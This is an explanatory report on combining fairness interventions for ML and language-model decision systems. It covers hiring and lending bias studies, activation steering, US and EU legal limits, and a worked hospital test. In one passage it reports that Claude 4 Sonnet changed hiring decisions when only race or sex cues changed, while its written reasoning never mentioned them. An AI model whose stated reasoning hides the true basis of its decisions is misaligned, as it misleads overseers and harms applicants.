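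Bias can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the gaps between demographic groups nearly disappeared. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

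The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of an applicant's race or sex were changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions against discrimination and also edited the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads. They averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. As the model read each CV, they moved its activations along both directions to the midpoint between the groups, leaving everything else unchanged.

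In four open models, this always reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. The main comparison is between instructions alone and instructions with editing, so it shows that editing added something to the instructions, but not whether the instructions added anything to the editing. A company that uses a model only through a vendor's service usually cannot edit activations.

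Other studies have also found that instructions are a weak remedy for bias. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that telling Gemma, one of Google's open models, that discrimination was illegal and unethical raised its bias score by 70 per cent for university admissions and more than doubled it for hiring. In this study the hiring bias favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so a company can't assume it knows which group its model favours.

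Fine-tuning reduced bias more than prompting did in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which compares the scores models gave to hedged and confident answers from job candidates. An instruction against bias reduced the average score gap by 10.5 per cent, adding a request for step-by-step reasoning increased the reduction to 22.5 per cent, and fine-tuning reduced the gap by 65.8 per cent.

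### Tests of two stages together

Few experiments combine interventions at two stages of a language-model system and also test each one alone. Arzaghi and colleagues did so with fairness-aware unlearning, which a developer could apply before releasing a model, and data augmentation, which a vendor could apply before training on its own records. Augmentation adds a copy of each training record with the person's sex changed. In one set of tests, the language model converted each record into numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to make a prediction. The table shows the demographic parity differences from these tests. ACS Employment is a census dataset about whether people have a job.

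| Dataset and model | Neither | Unlearning | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment, Llama | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| ACS Employment, Gemma | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| ACS Employment, Phi | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Adult, Llama | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.288 |
| Adult, Gemma | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Adult, Phi | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.289 |
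| German Credit, Llama | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| German Credit, Gemma | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| German Credit, Phi | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

On ACS Employment, the combination did far better than either method alone with all three models, and accuracy rose slightly. On Adult it made little difference, and on German Credit it was worse than the better single method every time. Arzaghi and colleagues also ran nine tests in which they fine-tuned the language model to make the prediction itself. Across all 18 tests, the combination left a smaller selection gap than either single method in seven, tied with the better one in two, and did worse than the better one in nine.

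Across all 18 tests, unlearning alone narrowed the selection gap 16 times and the combination 15 times. Arzaghi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the combination gives the most consistent improvements, citing its lower p-values against the uncorrected model. Those p-values match a calculation that uses all 18 tests for the combination but only nine for each single method, and more tests tend to produce lower p-values.

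They also combined unlearning with self-debiasing, which prompts the fine-tuned model again to revise its answer. The combination produced a smaller selection gap than either method alone in four of nine tests, and a larger gap than either in the other five. For Gemma on German Credit, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for unlearning alone and 66 per cent for self-debiasing alone. The tests covered only gender. All three models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models that many companies use.

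*Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb, 2024) tested combinations of fairness interventions on text from medical insurance appeals. With Fairlearn, the best single method reduced the largest selection gap from 27.4 to 21.4 percentage points, and the best combination reduced it to 17.9. However, the combination lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the single method. With IBM's toolkit, neither single methods nor combinations made a noticeable difference. The interventions were applied only to the final classifier and its data, so the results do not show what happens when a developer corrects a language model and another company then adapts it.

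Neither Arzaghi and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks tested separate cut-offs for each group, so their experiments include no equivalent of the best results for pre-processing followed by post-processing, which came from the recidivism data. A company that screens CVs with a language model would have to test that combination itself.

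## How can a team tell which stages it needs?

A company that has to run its own tests should first rule out the stages it cannot access and those it cannot legally use.

| Team | Data | Training | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the records and trains the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can only retrain | Weights at most | Yes | Yes |
| Buys a finished model | No | No | Yes, ideally with scores |

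A team may be able to retrain its model but not change the data, for example because another department maintains the records. It cannot correct labels, but it can add a fairness penalty and, if its software accepts weights, reweight the records. A team that buys its model, like the Ontario college, has to collect for itself the group and outcome data that most output corrections need.

### US limits on group-specific rules

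In the United States, the separate cut-offs for men and women in the hiring example would probably be illegal. Title VII bans employers from refusing to hire people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same section, *Unlawful employment practices* (U.S. Code, 2011), also forbids employers to adjust scores, use "different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on any of those grounds. A court might decide that a model's score is not such a test, but a company that ranks applicants by score would be taking a large risk by using separate cut-offs.

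The ban rules out some pre-processing methods and allows some post-processing ones. Researchers class feature repair as pre-processing, but a company that applies it to new applicants adjusts their scores according to sex. Reweighing, label correction and training penalties change only how the company builds the model. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, every applicant faces the same rule. That is easier to defend, although the company may still have to justify using sex in training. The company can also move the single cut-off that applies to everyone, which can change the gap by itself.

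A US employer therefore can't safely copy the pair that did best on the recidivism data, because the pair's second step changes decisions based on a person's group. The best pair to test would be a data correction with a training penalty.

Lenders face a similar limit, even though federal policy has weakened one of the main legal reasons for reducing disparities. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that on 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, effective 21 July. KPMG notes that the rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. A lender thus has less federal pressure to close an unintended gap but still may not close it by openly treating groups differently. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026)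 links the rule to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. States can be stricter, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey. It also predicts lawsuits against the rule.

### EU rules on sensitive data

In the European Union, a team may first have to check that it can legally hold the data, because data-protection law restricts "special categories" of personal data. The list reproduced with the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company that compares men with women therefore doesn't need a special exception, though the ordinary data-protection rules still apply.

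The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Since 27 July 2026, the new Article 4a has also covered organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends.

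These conditions seem to fit corrections to the data or the training better than group-specific cut-offs. A team can delete ethnicity records after training a model, but to apply separate cut-offs it needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The ban on sharing also makes it hard for a vendor and its customer to use the same sensitive records, the vendor to correct the training and the customer to correct the outputs. Even if a team is allowed to process the data, a group-specific rule could still be direct discrimination.

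The European Union's regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules that already apply. By October, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies do not yet have an official standard for testing bias.

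### What developers use

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 GitHub projects that used fairness libraries. About 70 per cent were tutorials or experiments. Among the 60 that tackled real problems, in-processing was the most common type of correction, at 44.8 per cent, followed by pre-processing at 37.9 per cent and post-processing at 17.2 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 29 corrections, and they don't show how many projects combined stages.

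Popularity may also depend on which software is still maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) identified 62 open-source fairness tools, but developers were actively maintaining only 32 per cent of them. About half of the active ones offered in-processing. Neither study covers private company code, and neither tested whether the popular methods worked better. In 4,212 posts about problems with the libraries, Das and colleagues found that users often didn't know which method to choose or how to check its results.

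### Matching the remedy to the cause

Black, Naidu and colleagues argue in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) that teams too often force a model to satisfy some fairness measure without asking what caused the disparity. They recommend tracing the disparity to a particular choice, changing that choice and testing again. Some of these choices, such as what the model should predict, come before any of the three usual stages.

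One example is a system that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with other signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and found that the same cost corresponded to different levels of illness in Black and white patients. Equalising the errors in predicted cost would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong target.

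A few checks can suggest where to start.

| What the team finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Labels disagree with an independent measure, more so for one group | A different target, or corrected labels |
| The model ranks people in one group less well | Better features, more records or a different model |
| The gap is much larger on new records than in training | More data, a simpler model, or a correction fitted on separate records |
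| The ranking is good in every group, but the cut-off produces a gap | A different cut-off, or separate ones if lawful |

Finding the cause of a disparity is harder than the table makes it look. Black and colleagues gave 37 students who had all taken a machine-learning course a 45-minute lecture on how choices in a pipeline cause harm. The students then had 30 minutes to explain a disparity and propose remedies. One team blamed harm to Black families in child-welfare decisions on software that recorded only three racial categories, with no plausible mechanism connecting the two. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. This was one class with little time, but the researchers report similar difficulties among working developers.

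Searching for a fairer model without first diagnosing the source of the disparity can be slow. Under a 2020 agreement, the law firm Relman Colfax examined a lending model from Upstart, a consumer finance company, for racial disparities. The firm rejected standard fairness methods, apparently over legal concerns, and instead trained models on different sets of features and measured the disparate impact of each. It found a less discriminatory model that predicted somewhat less well, but Upstart had updated its model before the investigation ended.

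Black and colleagues think better diagnostic tools might have found an alternative sooner, though nobody has tested this. In experiments by Hays and colleagues, about 60 random retrainings captured most of the available improvement, so an undirected search isn't always slow. A team that chooses among finished models also uses race only to evaluate them. Black and colleagues expected this to attract less legal scrutiny than using race in training, but they wrote before the federal changes of 2025 and 2026.

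### A test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital has 400 places on a care programme for every 2,000 patients. Half the patients are from group A and half from group B, and the law allows the hospital to use a different cut-off for each group. The worst mistake is to leave out someone who needs care, so the hospital compares the groups' true positive rates. Before testing anything, it decides to accept a gap of up to five percentage points between those rates.

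The hospital then checks the labels. Doctors assess a random sample of patients without seeing the model's scores, and the hospital compares their judgements with its records. It sets aside 2,000 of the assessed patients for the final test. Before correcting any records, it divides all other patients into three sets: one to train models, one to fit cut-offs and one to choose between versions.

The hospital next tunes an uncorrected model properly. Black and colleagues cite two studies in which tuning made models fairer without reducing accuracy, and in one of them the strength of regularisation mattered most. The hospital then tries each available intervention alone before trying them in pairs. It gives every version the same number of training runs.

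All versions with separate cut-offs fit them using the same program, goal and records, which the recruitment study did not do. Each version must also fill exactly 400 places, so none can narrow the gap by selecting fewer people.

The hospital repeats all this on perhaps 20 random divisions of the three working sets, using new random seeds and choosing the winner again each time. If a different version wins almost every time, the differences are probably too small to matter. The divisions share patients, so the hospital can't treat the results as 20 independent experiments.

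It also runs each version with the gap limited to 10, 5 and 2 points, and plots the number of patients missed against the gap to get a Pareto frontier for each version. A pair of stages might do better than a single stage only when the limit is 2 points, which wouldn't help a hospital whose limit is 5.

The team waits until this point to use the 2,000 patients it set aside, of whom 200 in each group need care. It tests the winning pair, each half of the pair alone, and the uncorrected model. Suppose these are the results.

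| Version | Needed care but missed (A, B) | Selected without needing care (A, B) | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 48, 88 | 78, 58 | 20 points, favouring A |
| Labels corrected | 44, 68 | 60, 52 | 12 points, favouring A |
| Separate cut-offs | 72, 68 | 62, 78 | 2 points, favouring B |
| Both | 60, 56 | 54, 62 | 2 points, favouring B |

Correcting the labels alone finds more of the patients who need care, but leaves the gap between the groups above the five-point limit. Using separate cut-offs alone meets the limit. Doing both also meets it, and misses 24 fewer patients than separate cut-offs alone, 12 fewer in each group.

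The test is less conclusive about the gaps. Ferrara recommends working out the smallest disparity that a sample of a given size can reveal. Here the measured gap has a standard error of nearly five points, so the hospital can't be sure that the true gap is within its limit. The hospital would need nine or ten times as many patients to measure the gap to within three points either way.

### The cost of trying many combinations

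The hospital needs an untouched test set because the best of many results is usually partly lucky. Suppose it had tried 50 versions on the same test records, and every version still left the original gap of six points. If each measurement had a standard error of two points and the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 1.5 points on average. The hospital would report that it had removed three quarters of the gap, even though no version had reduced it.

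In practice the errors are correlated, because every version is tested on the same people. If the correlation is 0.75, the exaggeration halves and the best version appears to leave about 3.8 points.

Comparing more combinations makes this worse. If the stroke study's 107 combinations and 12 single methods had all been equally good, with independent errors, the best combination would still have looked better than the best single method by about 0.9 standard errors, or 1.8 points in this example.

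A pair of stages also has a built-in advantage on the records used to choose between methods. If the team can turn off either stage during the search, the search includes both single-stage methods, so the best pair will score at least as well as either one on those records. It can score worse only on records that weren't used to make the choice.

A team that has diagnosed wrong labels can test three or four sensible pairs instead of dozens, which lowers the risk of choosing a pair that only suits its test data. Black and colleagues cite warnings of the same problem in published research, where reusing the same few datasets leads to methods that suit those datasets and may not work elsewhere.

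### When to keep the second stage

The relevant comparison is between the pair and the best single intervention that meets the same limit, which for the hospital is separate cut-offs. Suppose the pair found 44 patients that the cut-offs alone had missed, and missed 20 that the cut-offs alone had found. The net gain is 24 patients, with a 95 per cent range of about 8 to 40. This comparison is much more precise than the measured gaps because both versions were tested on the same patients.

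If the hospital had decided in advance that finding five more patients would justify the work of correcting labels, it should keep both stages. If the net gain were three, with the same uncertainty, it should use the cut-offs alone. A second stage adds ongoing work, because the hospital has to refit the cut-offs every time it corrects new labels and retrains.

A smaller gap would not justify the second stage if the pair achieved it by missing more patients in both groups, or if the pair's advantage disappeared when the hospital gave the single method better features or more tuning. If separate cut-offs were illegal, the hospital would instead compare corrected labels alone with corrected labels plus a training penalty, using one cut-off for everyone. In either case, it should repeat the final comparison on the next year's patients and remove the second stage if the advantage has disappeared.
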